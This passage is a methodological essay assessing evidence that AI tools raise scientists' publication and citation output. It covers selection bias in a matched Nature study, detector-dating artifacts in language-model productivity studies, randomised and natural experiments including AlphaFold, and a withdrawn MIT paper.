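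### A hidden resource worth 27%

A single resource of this kind could produce the whole gap, even if AI had no effect on anyone. Suppose a place in a laboratory with better data, more staff and more contacts raises a scientist's later citations by 60%, and 70% of adopters get such a place but only 20% of the matched non-adopters do.

If a scientist without the resource receives 100 citations a year, one with it receives 160. The two averages are:

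Adopters: 0.70 × 160 + 0.30 × 100 = 142

Non-adopters: 0.20 × 160 + 0.80 × 100 = 112

Dividing 142 by 112 gives 1.27, so the adopters have 27% more citations, slightly more than the study found. The same laboratory could also explain why adopters publish more papers. If it raised output by 20%, and the share of each group working there were the same as in the citation calculation, adopters would publish 9.6% more papers.

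This works only if most of the resource's benefit arrives after the matched years. Otherwise, non-adopters with equally good early records would tend to have the resource too. A postdoctoral post that starts in year four meets this condition, as does a doctoral project that takes five years to produce its main results.

The size of the gap depends on how much the resource helps and how unevenly the groups share it.

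| Resource raises citations by | Adopters who have it | Matched non-adopters who have it | Gap without any effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 20% | 27% |
| 60% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| 30% | 70% | 20% | 14% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 20% |

In the last row, every adopter has the resource and no one else does. Even then, a resource that raises citations by only 20% can't explain a gap of 24% by itself. To attribute the whole matched gap to something other than AI, a critic therefore has to assume at least one large advantage or several smaller ones that tend to occur together. Advantages often do occur together in science, since rich laboratories also attract strong students and well-connected collaborators.

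Hao and colleagues could have checked some of this. For other parts of the study, they gathered 31.1 million funding records from 32,437 agencies and used OpenAlex's data on institutions to compare dropout rates. They don't report funding or institutions for the matched groups. If adopters and non-adopters had similar funding and employers, the hidden-resource explanation would be much weaker.

### Non-adopters chosen by their future

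The control group contains only scientists who never published an AI paper in the data. Nobody could have known this in year three, so the researchers had to use later publication records to pick the group. They therefore sorted scientists partly by how their careers turned out.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 scientists with the same early record and no AI paper so far, half will write 50 more papers and half will write 5 more. As before, each paper has a 0.75% chance of being flagged as an AI paper, and AI helps nobody. A flagged paper disqualifies a scientist as a control, which will eventually rule out about 31% of the prolific half but only 4% of the others.

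| | Will write 50 more papers | Will write 5 more papers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone without an AI paper in year three | 500 | 500 | 27.5 |
| Those who never have one | 343 | 482 | 23.7 |

A group of adopters with the same mix of later careers as the original 1,000 would average 27.5 papers. They would appear to publish 16% more than the never-adopters, who average 23.7, and that difference is larger than the study's 9.61% gap in papers. The real bias is probably smaller, because AI papers are concentrated among regular users and few careers differ by a factor of ten after an identical start. But excluding everyone who adopts later still biases the comparison in favor of adopters, because it removes some of the most productive people from the control group.

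The measured gain could also be too low. If only half of the adopters used AI themselves, and only they gained, an average gain of 9.61% would mean a gain of about 19% for those users. If some scientists in the control group used AI without mentioning it, the comparison would also understate any real benefit.

### "AI itself contributes"

Hao and colleagues conclude from the match that, once they account for differences in scientists' "original achievements", "AI itself contributes to the observed advantages". This causal claim, made in the main text, goes further than their caveat in the discussion that they "cannot fully identify the causal linkage".

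Matching scientists with similar early careers rules out one explanation for the gap, that adopters were already visibly ahead. The laboratory, the supervisor and the scientist's own plans remain possible causes, so the match doesn't establish that AI explains even part of the gap. The two statements could be reconciled by reading the first as a claim that AI explains part of it and the second as an admission that the size of that part is unknown, but the first claim would still not be established.

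In both cohorts, the adopters pull ahead after they adopt AI, but this timing is weaker evidence that AI is responsible than it appears. Matching makes the groups equal up to the year of adoption, so any difference between them, whatever its cause, can only appear afterwards. To reach a 24.45% lead in seven years, adopters' citations need to grow only about 3% a year more than their matches' do, and a slightly more ambitious group might manage that.

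Public discussion tends to omit this caveat. In a radio report carried by WYSO (2026), Evans said of individual scientists that AI has "been great for them". Even sceptics accept the headline ratios as effects of AI. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth (2026) argued that AI may help scientists thrive in a bad reward system without improving science, but said the tools "turbocharge individual scientists" and didn't mention the matched comparison. The argument would change if the boost were 10% instead of 200%, because scientists would have much less reason to chase AI-friendly topics.

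Outside critics have paid more attention to the study's other main result, that AI narrows the range of topics scientists work on. In the comments on Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell's newsletter, a Google DeepMind employee pointed out that the AI papers will partly reflect where AI was already suitable. The comment was about topics, but the point applies equally to careers if plentiful data also help people publish faster.

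Another reader there objected that a definition of AI that includes principal component analysis is too broad to be useful, and asked why linear regression shouldn't count as well. The breadth of the definition limits the causal conclusions because matching can only estimate the average effect of all the methods classified as AI. If convolutional networks helped their users a lot and older statistical methods did nothing, an average of 10% would understate the benefit for the first group and overstate it for the second.

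There doesn't seem to be a published reanalysis of the match itself. The closest formal dispute is about language models. Renault and colleagues argued that dating adoption from a first flagged paper can produce an apparent gain where there is none. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, whose work they criticised, replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026). They accept that the problem is real but argue that it is too small to explain their result, which held in several designs built to avoid it. They also repeat that adoption and its timing aren't random, and they don't claim that any of their estimates is causal. The Nature study's conclusion that *AI itself contributes* is stronger than theirs and rests on a simpler design. A recent review, *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), likewise concludes that studies of language models, including one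 with matched groups of authors, don't yet establish how much of the link with output is causal.

### A better comparison with the same data

Hao and colleagues' data would support a much stronger test. It would first match each adopter with scientists who published their first paper in the same year and work in the same field, preferably on the same topic. The matched scientists should also have similar numbers of both papers and citations in each year up to adoption, instead of being matched on each measure separately. The researchers could also match on institutions, co-authors and author positions, which OpenAlex records.

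Exact matches on so many characteristics are hard to find, but researchers can match people approximately. In its study of AlphaFold, the Innovation Growth Lab (2025) used coarsened exact matching, which sorts people into broad bands, such as three to five papers or an institution in the top tenth, and compares only those in the same bands. Hao and colleagues had millions of non-adopters to choose from, so they could use fairly narrow bands.

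The controls should be scientists who had not yet published an AI paper, whether or not they did later. A chemist who adopts AI in year three could then be compared with chemists who adopt it in year eight. The later adopters are likely to resemble the early adopter in ways the data don't record, such as an interest in computing or a willingness to try new methods.

Using later adopters alone would cause the opposite problem, because someone who first publishes with AI in year eight must still be in research that year. Kusumegi and colleagues therefore combined later adopters with people who never adopt. For each month, they matched authors whose first flagged paper appeared that month with authors who had published as many papers that month and had no flagged paper yet.

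If AI works, this makes the estimate too low, since some of the controls start to benefit as well. Suppose AI raises output by 10% and a fifth of the controls have adopted it by year ten. Their group's average rises by 2%, and the measured gap shrinks to about 8%:

1.10 ÷ 1.02 = 1.078

An estimate that is slightly too low is easier to interpret than one that could be wrong in either direction.

Researchers could then compare changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. If adopters go from 10 citations a year to 25 while their controls go from 12 to 22, the adopters gained 15 and the controls 10, so the estimated effect of AI is 5 extra citations a year. This removes any fixed difference between the groups, including differences nobody measured. The method works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI.

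No one can observe what would have happened without AI, but researchers can check whether the groups were already changing at different rates before adoption. The check requires leaving some years before adoption out of the match, because matched years will agree by design. The study's fifth-year cohort might already allow this. If the caption is right and the researchers matched only the first three years, a gap that opened in year four, before anyone in the group had an AI paper, would point to selection. If the text is right and they matched all five years, this cohort can't be used for the check.

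Researchers could also rerun the whole analysis with AI flags assigned at random. Any gap that remained would indicate how much of the 9.61% or the 24.45% the method produces by itself. Renault and colleagues used this check in the other dispute, and it would also measure the counting problem in the headline ratios.

Even with this design, it would be hard to isolate the effect of AI for a scientist who starts using it because of a move to a better laboratory. The move and the first AI paper come close together, and the scientist's earlier record looks ordinary, so either the move or AI could explain the later success.

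## Scientists before and after they began using language models

Several teams have compared scientists' output before and after the scientists began using language models, with non-users as a reference. Papers published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 were written without it, so they provide a baseline for each scientist's output.

### Each scientist as their own baseline

These studies use difference-in-differences: each scientist's earlier output is the baseline, and the change among non-adopters shows what would probably have happened anyway. Studies that count papers usually compare proportional changes:

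effect = (adopters after ÷ adopters before) ÷ (non-adopters after ÷ non-adopters before)

If adopters go from 2 papers a year to 3 while non-adopters go from 2 to 2.4, their output grows by factors of 1.5 and 1.2, respectively. Dividing 1.5 by 1.2 gives 1.25, so the estimated effect of AI is 25% more papers.

The estimate is correct only if both groups' output would have changed by the same proportion without AI. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. It would fail if many scientists who started using ChatGPT in 2023 had also just won a grant.

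Researchers usually check whether the gap between the groups was steady before adoption. A steady gap is reassuring, but something else could still have changed when the scientists began using AI.

### More preprints after the first flagged abstract

In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied this design to three preprint servers, arXiv (physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). They collected 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. They left out five AI-related categories on arXiv so that the boom in AI research wouldn't drive the result. They then tracked the monthly output of 168,553 authors from January 2022. These authors had each posted at least four preprints between 2018 and 2021, so the results don't cover newcomers.

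The researchers didn't know who used ChatGPT, so they built a detector. They asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite abstracts from before its release and measured how often each word appeared in the originals and in the rewrites. The detector uses the words in a new abstract to estimate α (alpha), the share of its sentences that AI wrote or modified. An abstract counts as AI-assisted if α is above 0.1.

Authors count as adopters from the month of their first AI-assisted abstract. The comparison group is authors who never have one, and each of them is assigned a random "adoption" month. The table shows how much more adopters posted after adoption, relative to that group.

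| Authors | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% |
| East Asian names | 43.0% | 70.9% | 70.1% |
| Asian names, institutions in Asia | 37.7% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Caucasian names | 25.7% | 41.5% | 46.5% |
| Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries | 23.7% | 40.0% | 46.2% |

Kusumegi and colleagues inferred these groups from names and affiliations. They suggest that authors who find writing in English harder have more to gain from a tool that does the writing for them. The increase appeared in all 86 arXiv fields with at least 200 authors.

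The size of the increase depends on the statistical model, though. In a simpler linear model, adopters posted 0.83 extra preprints a year on arXiv, 0.66 on bioRxiv and 0.55 on SSRN. Authors in the sample averaged 2.38, 1.65 and 1.83 preprints in 2022, so these are increases of about 35%, 40% and 30%. The SSRN figure is about half the 59.8% in the table.

### Polished writing and publication

Kusumegi and colleagues also asked whether complex writing still signals good research. They measured complexity with the Flesch formula, which combines sentence length and syllables per word. They used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a proxy for a preprint's quality.

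Preprints with more complex abstracts were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The researchers concluded that complex AI-written language "often disguises weak scientific contributions".

The reversal is consistent across the servers, but it is small after the researchers control for field and month of posting. On arXiv, an abstract that scores 25 points higher for complexity has about 11% higher odds of publication if it is human-written and 20% lower odds if it is AI-assisted. With those controls, the differences shrink to about 5% in each direction. The researchers found the same reversal in reviewers' scores at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. A 25-point increase in complexity was associated with a score 0.13 higher for human-written papers and 0.08 lower for AI-assisted ones, on a scale from 1 to 10.

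Weak research is one possible cause. Another is that editors have learned to recognise AI prose and distrust it, whatever the quality of the work. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 health informatics articles, also suggests that AI-assisted writing isn't simply a sign of less serious scholarship.

### Why the month before adoption looks quiet

The more serious dispute is about the rise in output. An author's first flagged abstract is more likely to appear in a month when they post many preprints, so Kusumegi and colleagues left the month of adoption out of their overall estimate. But Renault and colleagues showed that the months before adoption also cause a problem.

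By definition, an author has no flagged paper between ChatGPT's release and the month of adoption. Months with few papers are more likely to meet that condition, so they are over-represented. If papers arrive at random, average output in the month before adoption is μ × (1 − *p*), where μ is the author's normal output and *p* is the chance that any one paper is flagged. After adoption the condition no longer applies, and output returns to μ. The apparent increase is therefore:

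1 ÷ (1 − *p*) − 1

With *p* at 20%, an author who normally posts one preprint a month averages 0.8 before adoption and 1 afterwards. This looks like a 25% gain, but the author hasn't changed. A perfect detector wouldn't fix this, because the error comes from dating adoption by the first flag. The usual test for parallel trends can miss it, since the condition lowers average output by the same proportion in every month between ChatGPT's release and the first flag.

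Renault and colleagues rebuilt the arXiv analysis and then replaced the detector with flags unrelated to AI. They also ran the detector on preprints from before ChatGPT existed. The percentages below are converted from their average coefficients.

| What triggers "adoption" | Apparent increase in output |
|---|---|
| AI detector | 43% |
| The word "data", "paper" or "find" in the abstract | 45% |
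| A random flag | 35% |
| AI detector, before ChatGPT | 12% |

The 43% comes from a coefficient of 0.36. The original 36.2% may be the same kind of coefficient read directly as a percentage. Université Paris-Saclay reports that the journal *PNAS* has since published the critique.

In their 2026 reply, Kusumegi and colleagues pointed out that the size of this artifact depends on the share of papers flagged. Their detector flags 14.7% of papers, which by the formula would produce a false gain of 17%. When they flagged papers at random at the same rate, the detector's coefficient was still 0.119 higher than the random flag's, or about 13%. With a stricter threshold of 0.5 for α, the excess was about 20%. They argue that these figures are conservative because both flags tend to mark prolific authors, so the random flag includes some real adopters.

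Their own numbers make it hard to accept that the artifact is "small relative to the measured association", as they describe it. An excess of 0.119 is only a third of a coefficient of 0.36, so a random flag would reproduce roughly two-thirds of the original result. The formula alone accounts for more than 40% of the original result. The comparison is rough because the two teams built their detectors and samples separately.

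The reply is more convincing where it does not use the original dating rule. In one test, the researchers used flags from 2023 to identify adopters, then compared their output in the first halves of 2022 and 2024. Their output rose by 17% with the usual threshold and 25% with the strict one. But this test has no comparison group, so any general growth in preprints would count as an effect of AI.

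Another test kept a comparison group and included authors who began using language models later, whose low-output months offset those of the adopters. It showed an increase of 7% (95% confidence interval about 5% to 9%). The same tests showed essentially no increase in data from before ChatGPT, which is good evidence that the designs don't create a gain by themselves.

Kusumegi and colleagues describe the 7% as a lower bound because some of the comparison authors also start using AI. That would be true if adoption were random, but scientists who start using ChatGPT because a new grant has given them more results to write up would push the estimate upwards.

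The artifact could also exaggerate the differences between groups of authors. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) followed the same first authors over time. After ChatGPT's release, the estimated share of AI-generated sentences in their papers rose by 6.6 percentage points in non-English-speaking countries and 4.6 points in English-speaking ones. A detector flags more papers from a group that uses more AI, which makes that group's false gain larger. If it flags 10% of one group's papers and 25% of another's, the false gains are 11% and 33%. Some of the extra benefit for authors in Asia may therefore come from the method.

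### Peer-reviewed papers in the social sciences

Many hiring committees give preprints little weight, so it matters whether the extra manuscripts get published. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, 2025) examines peer-reviewed articles in economics, psychology and other social sciences. Its October 2026 revision covers articles from 2019 to 2025 in Scopus, a commercial database.

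The researchers started with 65 terms that earlier studies had linked to AI-written text, such as "delve" and "tapestry", and kept the twelve whose use had at least tripled between 2021 and 2025. Authors count as AI-assisted writers if these terms make up a larger share of their titles and abstracts after 2022 than before.

The researchers then matched 53,709 of these authors one-to-one with authors whose use of the terms hadn't risen. They matched them on annual papers and journal prestige from 2019 to 2022, and on field, gender, career length, collaboration and how close their country's language is to English. Relative to 2022, the AI-assisted writers' output rose by 19% more than their matches' in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites the study's earlier estimates of 15% for 2023 and 36% for 2024.

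The 72% gain amounts to about half a paper a year, because the matched authors averaged only 0.64 papers in 2022. The gain was larger in countries whose languages are distant from English (97%) than in English-speaking countries (57%), and larger for early-career researchers (82%) than for senior ones (64%). The average prestige of the journals rose by only about 1%.

Filimonovic and colleagues matched authors on their number of papers in each year before 2023, so the two groups' average output moved together in those years by design. They nevertheless present this as support for parallel trends.

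The method of identifying AI-assisted writers creates a bigger problem. The twelve terms are uncommon, so an author with more papers after 2022 has more chances to use one. In an invented example, a group of authors had equal output and used none of the terms before ChatGPT. Afterwards, for reasons unrelated to AI, half write one paper in three years and half write four. Each paper has a 30% chance of containing a term.

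| | One paper after 2022 | Four papers after 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of counting as an AI-assisted writer | 30% | 76% |
| Chance of counting as a comparison author | 70% | 24% |

The "AI-assisted" group averages 3.2 papers and the comparison group 1.8, a 78% gap without any effect of AI. The gap could also grow from year to year, as it does in the study. The terms became more common over time, so a 2025 paper was more likely than a 2023 paper to put its author in the AI group.

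Filimonovic and colleagues acknowledge that this link may bias their estimate upwards, and add that the Nature study has the same weakness. Across their many checks, the estimated gain for 2025 ranges from 52% to 88%, but every check classifies authors by text from the same years in which it counts their papers. A better test would use only 2023 papers to identify AI-assisted writers and only 2025 papers to measure output.

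The size of the gain also depends on how output is defined. AI-assisted writers had 17% more co-authors in 2025 than the comparison suggests they would have had otherwise, so some of the extra papers may be mainly other people's work. The number of papers they wrote alone rose by 36%, half the overall gain, with no significant rise in 2023.

*Return of the solo author* (2026) found a related change across whole fields. The share of single-author papers had been falling for years, but the decline stopped or reversed around ChatGPT's release. This analysis doesn't need to identify individual users, so it avoids the problem with first flags. But it has no non-adopters to compare with, and anything else that changed around the end of 2022 could have contributed.

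### Errors in detecting AI-written text

Detectors often disagree about which papers used AI. On a sample of arXiv abstracts, Kusumegi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between their scores and those of GPTZero, a commercial detector. With another published method, the correlation was only 0.15 to 0.30, depending on the preprint server.

They also tried stricter thresholds, which should reduce false alarms. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the estimated gain from 36% to 20% on arXiv, from 53% to 16% on bioRxiv and from 60% to 43% on SSRN. They attribute the drop to missed users, since people who use AI lightly end up in the comparison group and narrow the gap. Renault and colleagues argue that fewer flags produce a smaller artifact. Both effects would lower the estimate, so the drop doesn't favor either explanation.

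With strict thresholds, output also appeared to start rising before the detector's first flag. Kusumegi and colleagues interpret this as earlier AI use that the detector had missed. But the parallel-trends assumption could also have failed, if already productive authors were becoming more productive before they adopted AI.

False positives are common enough to affect the results. Renault and colleagues' version of the detector produced an apparent gain of 12% before ChatGPT was released, so it must have flagged a fair number of abstracts written without it. In their tests, flagging 10% of papers at random produced a gain of about 17%. If the gain scales with the share of papers flagged, the detector was wrongly flagging around 7% of papers.

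A flagged abstract also doesn't show which author used AI. Kusumegi and colleagues used contribution statements on bioRxiv to check this, counting only people who had helped write the manuscript, and found a similar rise in output.

Undetected users have become a larger problem as AI writing has spread. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that 89% of papers in PubMed Central, a large biomedical archive, had AI-assisted text by the end of 2025. A comparison group of "non-users" from that period probably consists mostly of users who edit carefully or whose AI text lacks the telltale words.

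This can hide most of a real benefit. Suppose that AI raises output by 20%, and that 90% of the flagged authors and 60% of the others use it. The groups' averages rise by 18% and 12%, and the measured gain is only about 5%:

1.18 ÷ 1.12 = 1.054

The same reasoning makes the social science result harder to explain. As more comparison authors took up AI, the gap should have tended to shrink, but it grew from 19% to 72%. Heavier use, better models or the increasingly common marker words could explain the growth.

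### Next to the Nature study's matched gaps

The two language-model studies can be compared with the Nature study on its matched gap in papers (9.61%) but not on its matched gap in citations (24.45%), because neither measured how often adopters' new papers were cited.

| Comparison | More papers from adopters |
|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues, matched scientists in year ten | 10% |
| Kusumegi and colleagues, original estimates | 36% to 60% |
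| Kusumegi and colleagues, comparison group with later adopters | 7% |
| Filimonovic and colleagues, 2025 | 72% |

The 7% and 10% figures are close but measure different things. In the Nature study, AI mostly means methods for analysing data, such as neural networks, and the matched scientists had adopted them about seven years earlier. In the two language-model studies, it means help with writing, and the follow-up lasts from a few months to three years. A chemist who trains a neural network but writes the paper unaided therefore counts as an adopter only in the Nature study.

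Writing help could plausibly raise output faster, because almost every paper needs writing and few need a neural network. But a chatbot that only polishes the English may add less to each paper than a neural network, which can produce a result the scientist couldn't have obtained otherwise.

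## Experiments and natural experiments on AI in research

Before-and-after comparisons still depend on which scientists choose to use AI. A randomised experiment removes that choice. If a coin toss decides who gets an AI tool, ambitious people and members of rich laboratories are equally likely to be in either group. In the formula *R* = *E* × *S*, *S* is the ratio there would have been without AI. Randomisation makes *S* equal to 1 on average, so the measured ratio *R* estimates AI's effect *E*. The groups can still differ by chance, but less so as the sample grows.

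Random assignment also solves the counting problem. The researchers identify the AI group from their own list rather than from flagged papers, so prolific scientists are no more likely to be in it. But they must analyze everyone in the group they were assigned to, including people who never open the tool, because those who use it may differ from those who don't. The result, called an intention-to-treat effect, measures the effect of offering scientists AI, which is usually smaller than the effect on those who use it.

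In a natural experiment, an outside event takes the place of random assignment. For example, a company might release a tool that happens to help one group of scientists more than another. Researchers then have to argue that the two groups would have developed alike without the tool.

### AI comments on 31,020 preprints

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI feedback changes what scientists do with their manuscripts. They started with 34,340 preprints posted on arXiv between January and June 2024. Within each of 150 fields, they randomly chose about half of the papers to receive feedback. Authors in this group got an email with a private link to a review of their manuscript, alternative titles and a grammar check, all produced by a system built on language models. The other authors got nothing.

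By the time the comments were ready to send, 3,320 papers already had a new version online, and the team dropped them from both groups. Dropping papers after randomisation can reintroduce selection, but the feedback can't have influenced which papers dropped out because nobody had received any yet. That left 15,542 papers with feedback and 15,478 without.

Over the next month, authors posted an average of 0.044 revised versions per paper in the feedback group and 0.039 in the control group. That is a 12.55% increase, but only about one extra revision for every 200 papers, or fewer than 80 in the whole feedback group. Some authors probably never opened the email. If only a quarter did, and the rest were unaffected, the increase among those who opened it would be about one extra revision for every 50 papers.

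The email also seems to have made authors more likely to use AI later. The team collected the preprints that authors posted over the following year and estimated how much of the abstracts' text came from a language model. Among authors whose earlier writing showed little sign of AI, the estimated share averaged 15.0% in the feedback group and 14.2% in the control group. Detectors make errors, but random assignment should spread the errors evenly across the two groups.

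| Group | Increase in revisions | Increase in later AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 12.6% | 5.3% |
| No contacted author in an English-speaking country | 19.9% | 8.2% |
| Fewer references | 26.4% | 6.3% |
| Lower h-index | 20.2% | 7.0% |
| Earlier in career | 18.9% | 6.2% |

The effects in the opposite groups, such as authors with a higher h-index, were smaller and not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues suggest that AI feedback helps most where scientists have few colleagues to criticise their drafts. The pattern is consistent, but a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another don't prove that the effects differ.

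An email about a paper might prompt its authors to revise it, regardless of the comments. The control group received no email, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the feedback from that of the reminder. Wang and colleagues argue that scientists would have treated an email without comments as spam. They also found hints that authors who received feedback made more substantive changes than the control group, while language and formatting corrections hardly differed between the groups.

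The experiment doesn't show whether the revisions improved the preprints, got more of them into journals or helped anyone's career. Researchers could follow the same two groups for years and compare their papers, citations and first projects as leader. But a single email would probably have too small an effect on careers to detect.

### Trials of AI for coding

Many scientists write software for their research, so trials with software developers offer some further evidence. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) summarises three randomised field experiments with 4,867 professional developers. Those with access to an AI coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks on average, and less experienced developers gained more. In another randomised study, AI tools from early 2025 made experienced developers about 19% slower on open-source projects they already knew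 well.

Even the larger gain would add little to a typical scientist's output if it affected only coding. If coding took up 20% of the work on a paper, the scientist could finish about 4% more papers:

1 ÷ (0.20 ÷ 1.26 + 0.80) = 1.04

AI that also helped with analysis and writing could raise output further, but these trials didn't test that.

### Proteins with and without a known structure

In July 2021, Google DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold2 and 365,000 predicted protein structures, and a year later it published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. The predictions were free, whereas determining one structure in the laboratory can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Their accuracy surprised most structural biologists, so few researchers can have planned their careers around them.

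*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compares how research on two groups of proteins changed after the release. The control group is the roughly 8% of the 546,646 proteins in the sample whose structures biologists had already determined, so a prediction added little. The treated group is the other 92%, for which a prediction was often the first structural information anyone had. Hill and Stein left out papers that report structures because they wanted to measure the effect on other research.

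This comparison doesn't depend on which scientists adopt AI, so ambitious adopters can't bias it in the usual way. But the solved and unsolved proteins are very different. From 2017 to 2020, solved proteins had an average of 4.83 linked papers, and unsolved ones had 0.55. Hill and Stein therefore compared growth rates instead of absolute numbers, and found that paper counts for the two groups had been growing at similar rates before the release.

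After the release, research on unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to solved ones, depending on how papers that cover several proteins are counted. By 2024 the difference had reached 35% to 40%. Papers on unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which suggests that the predictions contributed to the shift. But only about 2% of all protein papers cited it, so AlphaFold could explain the whole shift only if many scientists used it without citing it.

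"Relative to" matters here, because the number of recorded papers fell in both groups. In the estimate that gives 16%, papers per year from 2022 onwards were about 39% lower than before for solved proteins and 29% lower for unsolved ones:

0.71 ÷ 0.61 = 1.16

Much of the fall is probably because the database's curators need time to read and add recent papers. If they tend to add papers on little-studied proteins sooner, part of the relative increase could come from that order rather than from AlphaFold.

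The increase also doesn't have to mean more papers in total. Suppose biologists would have written 100 papers on solved proteins and 100 on unsolved ones, and AlphaFold leads them to move ten from the first group to the second. The split becomes 90 and 110, a 22% increase in papers on unsolved proteins relative to solved ones, but the total is still 200. Hill and Stein describe their result as a change in the direction of research, and it doesn't show whether any biologist became more productive.

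### AlphaFold's effect on biologists

*The Impacts of AI at Scale* (Yu, 2026) comes closer to measuring careers because it follows scientists instead of proteins. It compares structural biologists, whose main task AlphaFold can do, with life scientists in other fields. Yu grouped scientists by field rather than by whether they chose to use AlphaFold, so the first group includes structural biologists who did not use it.

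AlphaFold didn't change the number of papers that structural biologists published. Citations to their new projects rose by 10%, and their publications in high-impact journals by 4%. These are averages over users and non-users, so the gains among users were probably larger. The estimates could be wrong if something else affected structural biology at the same time, such as improvements in electron microscopy.

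The unchanged number of papers is hard to reconcile with a large general effect of AI on output, since few AI tools have done as much for a field as AlphaFold. One explanation is that structural biologists kept doing experiments. Hill and Stein found that the number of structures determined in the laboratory stayed about the same after the release, even though many researchers were using the predictions. Crystallographers often need the structure of a similar protein as a starting point for interpreting their X-ray data. When no similar protein has been solved, they can start from an AlphaFold prediction instead. By early 2024, more than half of the structures determined in such cases, among those with a recorded starting point, began from one.

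*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) seems to contradict this, because it reports that AlphaFold increased experimental work. It compares proteins by how much of each structure AlphaFold predicted with high confidence. For proteins whose whole structure AlphaFold predicted with high confidence, the number of structures that laboratories deposited in the main public archive rose by 41%. Further structures of proteins already in the archive rose by 64%, while first structures of unsolved proteins didn't increase. This finding and the earlier one could both be true if laboratories mostly moved their work towards proteins with good predictions, because that would raise deposits for those proteins relative to others without raising the total.

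The Innovation Growth Lab compared researchers who built on AlphaFold with other structural biologists, after matching them on earlier characteristics. The AlphaFold group submitted 45% to 49% more experimental protein structures but published only 2.5% more papers. These researchers chose to use AlphaFold, so selection could have affected both figures, probably by raising them. Even so, the gap in papers was much smaller than the 9.61% gap the Nature study found after matching. Google DeepMind supported the AlphaFold study, although the Innovation Growth Lab reports that it kept full control of the method and analysis.

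The evidence on who gains from AlphaFold is mixed. Yu found that highly cited scientists were twice as likely as less-cited ones to use it successfully in their research, and that the citation gap between the two groups widened. Papers on protein structures also had more experienced lead authors on average than before, so there is no sign that AlphaFold helped younger scientists lead projects sooner.

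By contrast, Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025), in *AI-qualizing Science*, found that lower-ranked universities increased their share of papers in 17 top journals. The researchers divided 500 universities into four groups, each with a quarter of those papers before AlphaFold. In structural biology, the share of the lowest group, which contains 364 universities, rose from just over 24% to nearly 29% within two years of the first AlphaFold's appearance in 2018. But biologists didn't get access to the predicted structures until 2021, so AlphaFold is unlikely to explain most of that early rise. The timing fits an AlphaFold effect better in other protein research, where the lowest group's share rose from 26% to 30% in the two years after AlphaFold2. However, a university's share can rise because it hires more biologists, even if none of them advances faster.

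### The withdrawn study of a materials laboratory

In November 2024, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* seemed to provide what the other studies lacked, a randomised trial of AI among working scientists with commercially important outcomes. Its author, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, was a doctoral student in economics at MIT, and the economics blog Marginal Revolution published the abstract in a post of the same title (2024). The paper described the randomised introduction of an AI tool for discovering materials among 1,018 scientists at a US company. Teams with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

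The reported design was persuasive because introducing AI at random would have removed selection bias. The paper explained the results in detail, reporting that AI took over 57% of the work of generating ideas and that the best scientists could recognise its promising suggestions, while others wasted resources testing bad ones. It also described a drawback, claiming that 82% of the scientists were less satisfied with their work. According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, two leading MIT economists praised the study, and the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service cited it. Divakaruni and colleagues also cited it in February 2025, in a passage on how little evidence there was about AI in highly specialised work.

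That same month, MIT reviewed the paper after the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor raised concerns. On May 16, 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research, and that it had asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. Acemoglu and Autor, whom the paper thanked in a footnote, added that nobody should rely on the paper's findings in academic or public discussions. MIT didn't publish the details of its review, citing student privacy law.

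None of the paper's figures can therefore count as evidence that AI brings large gains or that top scientists gain most. Random assignment protects a study against selection bias, but readers also need to be able to check that the trial took place and that the data are real. Registering the trial publicly before it starts, naming the partner and letting other researchers inspect the data would all help.

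### What a trial of careers would need

One planned trial comes fairly close. *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) describes a study led by researchers at KU Leuven and the London School of Economics, running from February 2026 to June 2028. They plan to randomly assign doctoral students and junior economists either to immediate use of an AI tool that comments on working papers or to a waiting list. The trial will last 24 months, and the researchers will randomise the two career stages separately so that each is evenly split between the groups.

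Two years is long enough to count working papers but too short to measure most career outcomes. Scientists in the Nature study took an average of seven to nine years to go from their first paper to leading a project. A trial that started with doctoral students would therefore need about a decade to measure first leadership. Starting with postdoctoral researchers would shorten the wait, and grants and job offers could be measured sooner. The original AI tool would be out of date by the end, so it would make more sense to randomise continuing access to current tools than access to a single model.

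Researchers could randomise whole laboratories to keep colleagues from sharing the tool across groups. A funder that couldn't justify leaving some laboratories without the tool could give all of them access in a random order over several years. Laboratories still waiting would serve as controls for those that already had it. Once the last laboratory had access, the comparison would measure only the benefit of starting earlier.

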